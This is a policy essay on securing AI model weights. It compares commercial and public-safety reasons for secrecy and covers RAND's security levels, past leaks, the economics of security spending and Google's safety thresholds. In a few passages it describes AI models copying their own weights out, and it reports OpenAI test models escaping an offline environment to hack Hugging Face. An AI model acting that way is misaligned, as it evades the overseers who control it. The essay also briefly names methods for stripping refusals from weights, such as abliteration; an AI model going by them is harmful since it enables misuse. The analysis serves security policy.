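# Protecting AI Model Weights: Commercial Secret or Public Hazard

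## What are model weights, and why lock them up?

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, combines an architecture, which is a fixed arrangement of arithmetic operations, with billions of weights, which determine what those operations produce. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download (open weights). Others, including OpenAI and Anthropic, keep the weights of their leading models on systems they control and sell access to the models over the internet (closed weights).

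A developer can have two reasons for keeping model weights closed: the weights are worth a great deal of money, and those of a sufficiently capable model could help someone cause mass harm. These reasons have different implications for which attackers to plan for, how much risk of theft to accept, how long to keep the weights secret, who may decide to release them, and who is responsible if they get out. The two are easy to confuse because they often lead to the same precautions.

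### Expensive to make, cheap to run

Training starts with weights set to random numbers. The model receives some text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. An algorithm compares those probabilities with the token that does come next, then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Developers repeat this over an enormous body of text. The finished weights hold the model's abilities, but nobody can simply read them there, because no single number stands for a subject such as chemistry.

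This repetition makes training expensive. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND, cites public estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Training GPT-4 took as much computation as a single graphics processor could do in thousands of years. Running a finished model costs far less. The study puts it at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about two-thirds of a cent per thousand words. (It mistakenly prints this as the price of a single word.) At that rate, GPT-4 would have to write nearly 12 trillion words before running it had cost as much as training it. These are 2023 prices, and those for newer models differ, but the gap exists because training has to process the whole dataset, while running the model involves only the text a user puts in and gets back.

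All that spending produces what *Certified Safe* (2024), a policy paper on licensing frontier AI, describes as a single computer file. The paper considers obtaining this file functionally equivalent to having trained the model oneself. That is nearly right, because a thief gets the finished model, but building its successor also takes algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, describes these insights as scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, but adds that stolen weights can reveal some of them.

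Security efforts concentrate on the weights partly because they combine all the expensive inputs to a model, and partly because they are easier to guard than a developer's other secrets. An engineer can memorize an architecture, and much training data comes from public sources. The weights of a frontier model (one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time) run to terabytes, which makes them hard to move unnoticed. Few uses require anyone to read the whole file, so a developer can let its staff use the model through software, without copying the weights. However, customers expect the model to be online at all hours, which RAND treats as a hard constraint on how far a company can isolate the weights.

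### What a thief gains

Every request to a closed model passes through its developer's servers, so the developer can log the request, block it, ban the account that sent it and tighten a safeguard the same day. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a recent case in which Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic banned and reported accounts and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards, which it could do because Claude runs on a closed system that the company oversees.

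Someone who runs the weights on their own hardware leaves no such trail. They can also change the weights. Further training on a modest set of examples can weaken a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. A technique called abliteration removes refusals more directly, by finding the pattern of internal activity associated with refusing and editing it out of the weights. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that once people have the weights, the safeguards are "effectively meaningless". He was talking about models whose developers had published them, but the same methods work on a stolen copy.

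A developer cannot recall a stolen copy of its weights, and RAND lists only two things the thief still needs: the computing power to run the model and the model's architecture. Running a model with a file of several terabytes takes a cluster of specialised processors. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. Neither requirement is much of an obstacle to a state or a well-funded company, though the need for computing power probably rules out many amateurs.

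A stolen model may even be more dangerous than a published one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks by an international group of experts, stolen closed weights would carry risks similar to those of open weights, "but potentially without any of the mitigations". Thieves do not face the reputational, legal or commercial pressures that encourage legitimate developers to be careful. The weights themselves probably differ too, because a developer that plans to publish them can remove hazardous material from the training data beforehand, knowing that it cannot intervene later. A developer that expects to keep its weights private may rely instead on monitoring how people use the model, which it cannot do with a stolen copy.

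### Two reasons for secrecy

RAND's study gives both reasons in its first chapter. AI companies have always had a commercial motive to protect their models, and growing concern that future models may matter for national security adds a second motive, which is to protect the security and interests of the broader public. Companies ordinarily decide for themselves which attackers to worry about and how much to spend on stopping them. RAND considers this reasonable, perhaps even beneficial, when a company is mainly responsible for its own economic well-being. It is a problem when a breach would hurt other people, because one security team's idiosyncratic view could then have effects far outside the company. RAND therefore wants a common vocabulary that outsiders can use to question a company's decisions.

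The commercial and safety reasons for protecting weights need not apply to the same models. If a model writes excellent advertising copy but is useless for anything dangerous, its owner has a strong commercial reason to guard it, but the public has little stake in whether the owner succeeds. A narrow scientific model that earns nothing could help someone design a pathogen, yet its owner would lose almost nothing if it leaked. Frontier models are hard cases because the same file can be both commercially valuable and dangerous.

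Ro Khanna represents Silicon Valley in Congress and is the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China. In letters dated 30 September 2026 to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, he gave both reasons for protecting weights. Reuters' Alexandra Alper, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* (the agency's own machine translation of her story), quotes him as warning that the theft of advanced weights by a hostile non-state actor could endanger all of humanity, and that their theft by China could wipe out the American lead in AI with a single click. He asked the companies to describe their defences and provide data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to get at their weights.

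The first half of Khanna's sentence plainly states the public-safety reason. The second half is harder to classify, because the commercial reason also protects a lead over a rival, but the lead in the letter belongs to a country. Khanna also wrote that never before had a nation's security and economic prospects depended so heavily on the cybersecurity of a handful of companies. A national lead is like a commercial one in that it shrinks as rivals catch up, even if nobody steals anything. But as with public safety, most of the people who would bear the loss own no shares in the company. People arguing for locking up weights often slide from one reason to the other by using the word "security", so it helps to ask each time whose loss they have in mind.

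Republicans have mixed the two in much the same way. In April 2026 Senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley wrote to nine AI companies about Chinese espionage. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026) describes the targeted technologies as critical to "national security and economic leadership". Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) quotes the letter to Amazon, in which the senators ask how many Chinese nationals the company employs, how many have privileged access to weights, and how that number has changed.

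The commercial reason does not always favour stronger security, either. Security slows engineers down, and a company in a race may judge that the delay would hurt it more than theft. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express in November 2026, cites five people familiar with the matter who said staff had been warning OpenAI's leaders since before ChatGPT launched in 2022. Some of those staff concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. Will DePue, a researcher who left the company in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in defences against insiders, criminals and states. It also called protecting its technology "a matter of national importance", which is the public reason, though the company has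 an obvious commercial one too.

### RAND's scale of locks and attackers

How well a set of weights is protected depends on who is attacking. RAND sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It then defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by which class of attacker a system can stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adopted both scales unchanged in 2026.

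| Class and level | Attackers | Resources for one operation | What the security level means |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 / SL1 | Amateurs: hobbyist hackers, untargeted attacks | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Can likely stop amateur attempts |
| OC2 / SL2 | Professional opportunists: individual hackers, or capable groups on low-priority jobs | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Can likely stop most moderate-effort or untargeted professional attempts |
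| OC3 / SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies; also insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less money and skill but significant access | Can likely stop criminal syndicates and insiders |
| OC4 / SL4 | Leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies on standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Can likely stop most standard operations of this kind |
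| OC5 / SL5 | The most capable states on their few top priorities | 1,000 specialists with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | Could plausibly claim to stop most such operations |

The wording in the last column weakens towards the bottom. At SL5, RAND says only that someone could plausibly claim a system would hold, and in 2024 it judged SL5 "currently not possible". The requirements also rise steeply. SL1 consists largely of ordinary good practice such as multifactor authentication. SL3 is the first level to count insiders as attackers, and it requires restricted interfaces to the weights and two independent layers of security. SL4 requires four layers, plus hardware that caps how fast data can leave the system. SL5 requires eight layers and keeps the stored weights on a completely isolated network.

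RAND based the scale on interviews with about 30 experts. They largely agreed about the bottom two levels but disagreed sharply about the top two. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A claim to have reached SL4 is therefore more uncertain than a claim to have reached SL2. The scale also doesn't specify which level a given model needs, so a company that cares only about its revenue and a government that fears a biological attack can use it and choose different levels.

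### The record of thefts

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND, however, counts one leak of a leading model, arguably two, citing press reports about Meta and Mistral. Alper wrote in autumn 2026 that few cases of stolen weights are known, while OpenAI and Anthropic have often complained about distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of theirs.

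Security failures at AI companies are not rare, though. The Reuters investigation in The Indian Express covers several:

- In 2023 an outsider broke into OpenAI and took details about GPT-4. OpenAI said the intruder reached only Slack channels that were open to the whole company.
- In January 2026 a federal jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages of confidential AI information on behalf of China.
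- In July 2026 three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI, working with an Anthropic model, broke into ChatGPT accounts of OpenAI employees and reached the repository that holds most of the company's code. OpenAI says the weights are not in it.
- On 13 October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room.
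- In late October 2026 a startup called Cathedral Systems said it had hacked Anthropic and read Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive model details. Anthropic described the data as including business contacts and basic account records.

Reuters did not report any of these incidents as a theft of weights. The intruders reached, or allegedly tried to reach, discussions, documents and code, which fits RAND's view that know-how is harder to contain than one very large file.

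The absence of public cases is fair evidence that ordinary criminals have not been stealing frontier weights, but poor evidence about intelligence agencies. Criminals who sell or publish what they steal tend to reveal themselves. A state that wanted the model for its own use would have every reason to keep quiet, and so might the company it robbed. The company may not notice the theft, because copying a file leaves the original in place. RAND points out that advanced intruders mostly go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

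### Where the two reasons diverge

The table below compares the two reasons. Its entries are questions because people who agree that the weights should stay locked up still dispute the answers.

| | Commercial reason | Public-safety reason |
|---|---|---|
| What is protected? | How much revenue, and how much of a lead, would the owner lose? | How much harm would fall on people who have no dealings with the owner? |
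| From whom? | Is it enough to stop competitors, criminals and disloyal staff? | Must the holder also withstand the most capable states, or mainly groups bent on mass harm? |
| For how long? | Does the secret lose its value once a better model is on sale? | Does the need for secrecy end when others have the same ability, or only when society can defend against it? |
| Who decides on release? | May the owner publish the weights whenever that suits its business? | Should anyone else have the power to forbid publication? |
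| Who answers for a breach? | Is the loss the owner's own affair? | Does the holder owe anything to the people whom a thief goes on to harm? |

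## Who loses when weights are stolen, and what is prevention worth?

Who loses from a theft of model weights depends on what the thief wants them for. A rival company that wants the owner's customers mostly hurts the owner. A terrorist group isn't competing for those customers, so nearly all the damage it does falls on other people. An owner will pay to prevent its own losses but has much less reason to pay to prevent anyone else's.

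### What each thief would gain

In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee reviews the possible motives for theft and finds the commercial ones surprisingly weak. The post is short and, by his own account, hastily written, but useful because he keeps asking what the thief would do next. He considers states, hacktivists and even the model itself as possible thieves, but leaves out rival companies, which an owner with purely commercial worries would think of first.

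His main economic argument is that nobody could profit by selling public access to a stolen model. A state such as Russia doesn't have the processors or the scale to match OpenAI's prices. If the thief took an unreleased model, OpenAI could release its own best model and undercut the thief. That strategy would work against a thief who is short of computing power, but a rival developer already has data centres and customers, and may be able to run the model as cheaply as the victim can.

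The danger of exposure holds a rival back. Banerjee describes one way an owner could recognise its model in someone else's product. The owner trains the model to give a hidden response to a secret passphrase, and later types the passphrase into the suspect service. A company that has to worry about courts and customers would therefore probably keep a stolen model for internal use. It could study the architecture, or have the model write training data for its own systems, with none of the limits that developers place on paying customers. Banerjee expects a thief to learn little else about how the owner built the model, unless the owner had trained it on internal documents, in which case the thief could ask the model.

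How much the owner loses depends on how far ahead it was. In early 2025, the former OpenAI policy researcher Brundage wrote in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in the main race to build large language models. If that still holds, a close rival would gain a few months on the owner, and a company that had fallen far behind would gain more. People outside the industry would lose little, and customers might even pay lower prices for a while. The public's main worry would be that a second company held the weights, possibly with weaker security than the first.

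A state gains most from weights that it can use in secret. Banerjee thinks an unreleased model would be worth stealing if it sped up AI research. He imagines an internal OpenAI model that makes research five times faster, which a lagging country could use to overtake the leader. A state could also strip the model's safeguards and use it for mass surveillance or weapons development. It would have little reason to publish the weights or sell access to them, because other countries would then learn of the theft and retaliate diplomatically.

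If an intelligence agency steals a model and runs it on its own computers, the owner might lose almost nothing. The agency takes away no customers, and a theft that nobody discovers cannot damage the owner's reputation. The losses fall on the people under surveillance, the targets of any weapons or cyberattacks, and the owner's country, which loses some of its lead. The owner's losses begin only if the state gives the weights to its country's companies and they start to compete with the owner.

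An arrest may not settle who wanted a developer's secrets. *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (AP, 2026) describes a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. The criminal complaint contains no account of what the accused engineer planned to do with the recordings, and OpenAI said it had no indication that he had taken weights, source code or customer data. *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Detained in Spy Device Case as Saudi Royal Contacts Emerge* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that prosecutors later told the court about his contacts with a Saudi royal. Recordings of executives' meetings could be worth something to a government, a competitor or an investor, and the contacts alone don't show which. Attorney General Todd Blanche still called such theft of intellectual property a serious threat to national security, treating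 the company's loss as a loss to the country.

A criminal group could try to sell the weights or demand a ransom for not publishing them. Banerjee thinks a government in the AI race might pay $100 million or more, though he doubts the weights would be worth that if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) puts the usual estimate of the gap at three to six months. The gap may be smaller for some kinds of work. According to CBS News, the Chinese company Moonshot claims that its open-weight model Kimi K3 trails the best closed models overall but beats Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch.

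A short gap lowers the price of a model that drafts contracts, since a buyer could wait and get something similar for free. The discount should be smaller for a model that finds unknown flaws in software. Someone who has such a model three months before everyone else can break into systems that defenders have not yet searched with a comparable tool, and may keep that access long after the three months are over.

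Criminals who want to use a model rather than sell it have cheaper options than stealing weights. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes attackers who search the internet for other people's running models and send their own work through them. The victim pays for the computing, and the attackers avoid a provider's account bans. Stolen weights would free them from safeguards as well, but they would need to find their own cluster of processors. If a group managed it, the people it defrauded or hacked would suffer most of the damage. A specialist whom Fortune (2026) interviewed thinks AI makes attacks much easier for people who have some technical background but used to get stuck or take too long.

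A terrorist group would want a stolen model's help with a weapon and would have no use for its commercial value, so the owner would lose little until an attack took place. If investigators then traced the attack to the model, the owner might lose everything it had, but even that could be small beside the harm from an engineered pandemic. Banerjee does not worry much about less capable thieves because he considers states worse and scarier. He is probably right that few terrorist groups could break into a frontier developer, but they would not need to if somebody else published the weights. A state also has its own cities to protect from a pandemic, which gives it a reason for caution that a group seeking mass casualties may lack.

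Banerjee counts the model itself as a possible thief, because it might copy its own weights to computers that nobody monitors. Perrigo reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models under internal testing broke out of an offline test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a public repository of AI models, and that OpenAI's staff did not notice for several days. Developers can no longer assume that only people will try to steal weights, although moving terabytes of them would be easier to notice than that hack was.

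### What leaks have cost so far

Banerjee considers it very unlikely that anyone would steal weights to publish them for ideological reasons. Yet RAND counts one leak, and arguably a second, and in both cases the weights ended up on public websites. Neither leak seems to have required much hacking, because the owners had already given copies to outsiders.

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 as a language model for researchers and gave the weights to those it approved. A week later the weights were on the message board 4chan, according to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*. Meta said that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but that it would keep releasing models to approved researchers, as Nellis reported in *Meta to continue releasing AI tools despite leak claims*. In July 2023 it released the next version, Llama 2, which most businesses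 could use free of charge. Meta probably did not suffer a heavy commercial loss from the leak, since it gave away the successor within months. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley were concerned about harm to other people. They wrote to Mark Zuckerberg in June 2023 to ask how Meta had assessed the risks of LLaMA, and raised its possible use for fraud, malware and harassment.

In January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model on Hugging Face that closely resembled one the French company Mistral offered only to customers. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on X that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. He said it was a compressed, watermarked copy of an old model. Rather than demand its removal, he suggested on its Hugging Face page that the poster might credit Mistral. The company released a stronger model the following month, so keeping the old one secret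 would soon have been worth much less anyway.

Neither leak is known to have led to mass harm. This is weak evidence about the theft of a frontier model today, because the models of 2023 could do far less.

Two incidents at Anthropic in spring 2026 better distinguish the owner's losses from everyone else's, although neither involved weights. On 31 March the company accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) traces the leak to a debugging file accidentally included in a routine update. Competitors could read the tool's full architecture, its unreleased features and internal data on how Anthropic's models performed. It was the second such leak in just over a year. Nolan's *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (2026) reports that it came days after the company had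 accidentally revealed it was working on a model called Mythos.

VentureBeat put Claude Code's revenue at $2.5 billion a year and called the leak of its code a "strategic hemorrhage" of intellectual property. The damage was presumably much smaller than that revenue, since a rival with the code would still need a model as good as Anthropic's to use with it. The technology columnist Boran (2026) relays Anthropic's assurance that no customer data or weights got out. Attackers might find security flaws in the published code, but Anthropic could fix those in an update. The danger to the public was therefore limited, but competitors kept what they had learned from the code.

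The second incident had the reverse pattern. Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because the model can find previously unknown flaws in operating systems and browsers on its own. It gave access only to a limited number of technology and financial companies, for defensive use. In April it began investigating a report that outsiders had also gained access. The Insider's *Anthropic расследует утечку доступа к своей закрытой сверхмощной ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of reporting by the BBC and Bloomberg, says that a small group of users got in through someone authorised to work with Anthropic's models under an outside contract. Anthropic reported no evidence that they had compromised its own systems, and there was no sign of criminal use.

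Anthropic probably lost few sales, since it was keeping the model off the market, but strangers were using a tool it considered too dangerous to release. They had access to a running model, not a copy of the weights, so Anthropic could shut them out. If they had taken the weights, Anthropic might still have lost few sales, but nobody could have ended their access.

### Why an owner spends too little

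A company that protects its weights pays the full cost but receives only part of the benefit. The US Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) makes this point about cybersecurity in general: because some of the damage from an attack falls on others, a rational firm can still invest less than would be best for society.

The size of the shortfall depends on how quickly security spending reduces the chance of a theft. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) models how much a firm should spend. The model uses the chance t that someone attacks, the chance v that an attack succeeds against the security already in place, and the loss λ if it does. Multiplying t by λ gives L = tλ. The firm then chooses an amount z to spend on extra security, which changes the chance that an attack succeeds to S(z). This chance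 starts at v and falls as z rises, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before, and no amount of money brings it to zero.

Spending z reduces the expected loss from vL to S(z)L, so the net benefit to the firm is:

[v − S(z)] × L − z

A firm should stop increasing its security spending when one more dollar prevents only one more dollar of expected loss, because any further spending would cost more than it saves. Even a well-run firm will therefore choose to accept some risk.

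Getting a figure out of the model requires a formula for S. The simplest version of one that Gordon and Loeb use is:

S(z) = v / (az + 1)

Here a measures how effective the spending is. With this formula, an extra dollar prevents avL / (az + 1)² dollars of expected loss. Setting that equal to one and solving for z gives the best spend:

z = (√(vaL) − 1) / a

If vaL is 1 or less, the firm should spend nothing extra. The best spend never exceeds a quarter of vL, the loss the firm would expect if it did nothing. Gordon and Loeb prove a looser ceiling of about 37% of vL for two broad families of curves, a result that made the model well known.

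In 2015 Gordon and Loeb, with William Lucyshyn and Lei Zhou, extended the model to external harm. A self-interested firm still counts only its own loss in L, while the best level of spending for society accounts for everyone's losses. Courts can narrow this gap by making a firm pay for some of the harm to others, and Farrow and Szanton (2016), in *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance*, used legal cases to gauge how far courts do this.

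The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that someone is certain to try to steal a model's weights, so that L is the loss from a theft, and that the attempt has a 20% chance of success against present security. If a is 0.1 per $1 million, the first $10 million of extra spending halves this chance. A theft would cost the owner $1 billion and everyone together, including the owner, $100 billion.

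| | Counting only the owner's loss | Counting everyone's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a theft (L) | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| vaL, with L in millions | 0.2 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 20 | 0.2 × 0.1 × 100,000 = 2,000 |
| Best spend (z) | (4.47 − 1) / 0.1 = about $35 million | (44.7 − 1) / 0.1 = about $437 million |
| Remaining chance of theft | 0.2 / 4.47 = about 4.5% | 0.2 / 44.7 = about 0.45% |
| Expected loss to everyone that remains | About $4.5 billion | About $450 million |

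Raising spending from $35 million to $437 million would reduce everyone's combined expected loss by about $4 billion, or ten dollars for each extra dollar spent. The owner's expected loss would fall by only about $40 million, or ten cents per extra dollar, so the owner could not justify the increase on commercial grounds.

The ratio between the chance of theft the owner would accept and the chance society would accept does not depend on the invented values of v and a. At the best level of spending, the remaining chance of theft is √(v / aL), so if a theft costs everyone 100 times what it costs the owner, the owner will accept a chance ten times higher than society would. For example, if security spending were ten times less effective, the owner would spend about $41 million and leave a 14% chance of theft, while the best spend for society would be $1.3 billion, which would leave a 1.4% chance.

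With the original numbers, the model also implies that an owner who stood to lose $50 million or less would buy no extra security, even if a theft could do $99 billion of harm to other people. A laboratory whose narrow biological model earns no money could easily be in this position.

Secrecy about break-ins makes the shortfall worse. As Brundage points out, a company may never lose money or reputation over a hack that the public doesn't find out about, even though its users and the country suffer. If the owner in the example expected half of all thefts to stay hidden and cost it nothing, it would use a loss of $500 million in the formula instead of $1 billion. It would then spend about $22 million and leave a 6.3% chance of theft.

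### What the formula leaves out

Gordon and Loeb did not intend their model for catastrophic losses or for the protection of national assets. They assume that the firm is risk-neutral, meaning it regards a 1% chance of losing $100 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $1 billion. Most people would pay extra to avoid the chance of a disaster, and Gordon and Loeb say that a firm that would do the same should spend more. So if the other figures in the example were right, $437 million would probably be too little.

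The choice of curve also matters. In the second family that Gordon and Loeb examine, S(z) = v^(az + 1), badly exposed information is so expensive to secure that a firm may do best to protect moderately exposed information instead. In one of their numerical examples, spending is worthwhile only if v lies between about 10% and 70%. They mention a company trying to sell one of its divisions, where so many people could leak the news that policing them all would cost more than it saved. A developer's algorithmic insights are in much the same position, and Brundage would give up on protecting a large fraction of them to concentrate on the weights.

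A smooth curve implies that every extra dollar buys a little more safety, which may be roughly true of protection against ordinary criminals. Protection against states improves in large steps, because a capable attacker will look for any route still open. A developer that has closed four routes out of five may be almost as exposed as before. Gordon and Loeb accept that security must often be bought in large chunks, but argue that firms can usually spend in small increments. Doing so is easier for security staff and software than for the design of a data centre.

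Suppose the owner in the example has already spent $35 million, and its only further option is a $400 million package that would cut the chance of theft from 4.5% to 0.45%. Buying half the package would achieve nothing. Now suppose the government introduces a fine that doubles the owner's loss from a theft to $2 billion. On the smooth curve, the owner would raise its spending from $35 million to $53 million, and the chance of theft would fall to 3.2%. If the package is the only option, the fine changes nothing. The owner's loss would have to reach about $10 billion before the package was worth buying, and many companies could not pay that much. Modest incentives may therefore lead owners to improve their protection against burglars but not against intelligence agencies.

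The formula also measures security in dollars, but Brundage thinks the money an AI developer spends on staff and equipment matters less than slower research and later products. When fewer employees can reach the weights, some find it harder to contribute. When a company restricts each team to information about its own part of the work, fewer people look at each problem. A company could not accept a measure that halved its speed, he argues, or one that annoyed its researchers so much that they all left for a competitor. Most measures would do far less harm than that, but adopting them all at once would be very disruptive. Companies therefore tighten security gradually, doing as much as they think they can tolerate, and he expects this won't be enough to stop sophisticated states.

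By a rough estimate, delaying a model can quickly cost more than the security budget. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic's revenue was running at $19 billion a year in March 2026, or about $52 million a day. A developer would lose only part of its revenue while a new model was late, because customers would keep paying for the old one. But if it lost even a tenth, a one-week delay would cost about $36 million, more than the owner's entire $35 million.

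When security measures slow a company down, much of what it loses goes to rivals, whose products its customers buy instead. The company counts this as a cost, but for the public it is largely a transfer between firms, so the company has a second reason to protect its weights less than the public would like. This reasoning fails if the rival guards its own weights badly or answers to a hostile government, because then the public also loses when the careful company falls behind. Brundage similarly worries that the most extreme measures could destroy the advantage they are meant to protect. For example, American developers could not require everyone involved to have a security clearance, because they depend on too many people who are not citizens.

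He still believes that strong protection for weights is achievable, and that good software and hardware could make stealing a model much more expensive than recreating it. That should deter a rival that can train an equivalent model, but it may not deter a state that cannot buy the chips to do so, because that state has no cheaper alternative to theft.

Brundage proposes sharing the cost of security. If all the leading developers took the same measures at once, none would fall behind the others. He also wants governments to support research that no single company has enough reason to fund, such as confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect data while it is being processed. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on consultations with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields, similarly calls for public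 investment in security measures that individual companies cannot justify commercially. Participants ranked confidential computing fourth in importance and partnerships between government and AI companies sixth. Some of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI developers, and they disclose that the company could profit from their recommendations. The case for public funding does not depend on their judgment, however, because it follows from the difference between what the owner loses in a theft and what everyone loses.

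Cheaper security would help even if owners continued to ignore external harm, but they would keep part of the improvement as savings. Suppose public research made each dollar of security spending in the example ten times as effective. The owner would then cut its spending from $35 million to about $13 million, and the chance of theft would still fall from 4.5% to 1.4%. The level of spending that is best for society would also fall, to about $140 million, leaving a 0.14% chance of theft.

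## Which attackers must the weights be protected from?

A developer choosing a level on RAND's scale has to decide which attackers to stop, and that depends on whether it is protecting its revenue or the public.

A commercial owner worries about anyone who could profit from a copy at the owner's expense. Its main concern is rival developers, followed by criminals who might sell the weights or hold them to ransom, and employees whom a rival could bribe. SL3 should stop industrial spies, criminal syndicates and insiders, so it covers most of these threats. SL4 becomes worthwhile when a foreign state might steal the weights for its own companies.

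A developer protecting weights for the public's safety has to ask who could do serious harm with a copy, whether those people could get one, and whether society could adapt in time. This doesn't always lead to stronger security than protecting a commercial secret would. If a model would mainly help people who could never break into a data centre, a developer concerned only with public safety might accept security that a commercial owner would consider too weak.

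### Google's five thresholds

Google applies this reasoning in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the policy for models from its DeepMind laboratory. In version 3.1, released in April, Google identifies the main routes by which a model could lead to severe harm, then works out the minimum abilities a model would need for each route. It calls these critical capability levels. Google recommends a security level for each of them, using the goals of RAND's security levels but not the specific measures RAND lists.

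Three of the five thresholds call for "Security Level 2+", a level Google defined by adding measures to RAND's SL2 against insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. These measures may include a team dedicated to insider risk, background checks, a round-the-clock response team, and exercises in which testers imitate well-funded hackers. SL2+ is meant to stop some of the same attackers as SL3, but Google doesn't claim that it meets SL3.

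| Threshold | Level | Why theft would matter | Why Google stops at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons: the model gives people with low to medium resources enough help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to add severe expected harm | SL2+ | Defences against some of these weapons are hard to build, so a leak could be highly damaging | The people who would gain most are unlikely to be able to steal weights as an OC3 group could |
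| Cyber: the model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm | SL2+ | Well-resourced states might want the model | Automated defence and social adaptation could limit the damage, so the cost of more security to innovation is probably not justified |
| Manipulation (exploratory): the model can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour where the stakes are high | SL2+ | Misuse could cause severe harm on a large scale | The harm would develop more slowly, and society could defend itself |
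| Accelerated AI research: the model has helped to speed up AI progress well beyond historical rates | SL3 | A thief could use it to build more powerful models, with lasting effects on society's ability to govern AI | The acceleration would come from models working within the developer's wider systems, so the weights alone are worth less |
| Automated AI research: the model can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost | SL4 | A thief with enough computing power could quickly reach far more dangerous abilities, perhaps before any defence existed | Google gives no reason for stopping short of SL5 |

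Google doesn't mention competitors in any of these reasons. It explains that the framework considers only severe risks from powerful capabilities, and that other security considerations may lead it to exceed these levels. Some of that extra protection may be for commercial reasons. The table therefore shows what a large company thinks public safety alone requires.

Commercial interests do reappear in the last column, as harm to innovation. Some of that harm falls on the public, which waits longer for useful products, but the company bears it first. In the weapons row, the stated argument depends entirely on who could steal the model, not on the burden of security.

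Google's reasoning is different in the cyber row. It concedes that powerful states might want the weights and that SL2+ isn't meant to stop them, but accepts the exposure because it expects defenders to adapt after a theft. That is plausible for a large technology company that can search its own code with a similar model and send out fixes within days. A hospital or water company may take months to install them, so the argument depends on how quickly the slowest important defenders can adapt.

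Manipulation gets SL2+ for a similar reason, although Google calls research on the subject nascent and expects that its assessment may change substantially.

SL3 seems poorly suited to a model that accelerates AI research. It should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, but a syndicate has little use for such a model, since frontier research also takes skilled staff and huge amounts of computing power. Rival developers and states could exploit it, and SL3 isn't designed to stop a leading intelligence agency. Google argues for SL3 on the grounds that any thief would get only part of what makes the research fast. If so, the security level should rise as models do more of the work without the systems around them, as it does in the last row.

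At SL4, Google is willing to let security substantially hinder innovation, but it insists that the whole field adopt this level of security together. It makes the same point less forcefully about every level in the table, and reserves the right to accept less security in some circumstances. It also notes that security against theft protects against a model copying its own weights out.

### When the thief and the user are different people

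Google's argument about weapons leads to a fairly low security level for a very serious danger. Google argues that a model would most help people with little money or training, who are bad at breaking into companies like Google. On this view, a state that could steal the weights would gain less from them because it probably has weapons scientists already.

A group that could never break into Google could still buy a stolen copy of the weights, or download them if a more capable thief published them. The stated rationale addresses neither possibility because it assumes that the thief and the user are the same person.

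How serious the gap is depends on who steals the model. A state would probably keep it to itself. A criminal syndicate wants money and would probably rather sell to a government than to terrorists, who are likely to be poorer and would attract more police attention. But a syndicate that demands a ransom has to be willing to publish the model if the victim refuses to pay, or its next victim will refuse too. An insider with a grievance may not want money. The leaks of Meta's LLaMA and Mistral's model both ended in publication.

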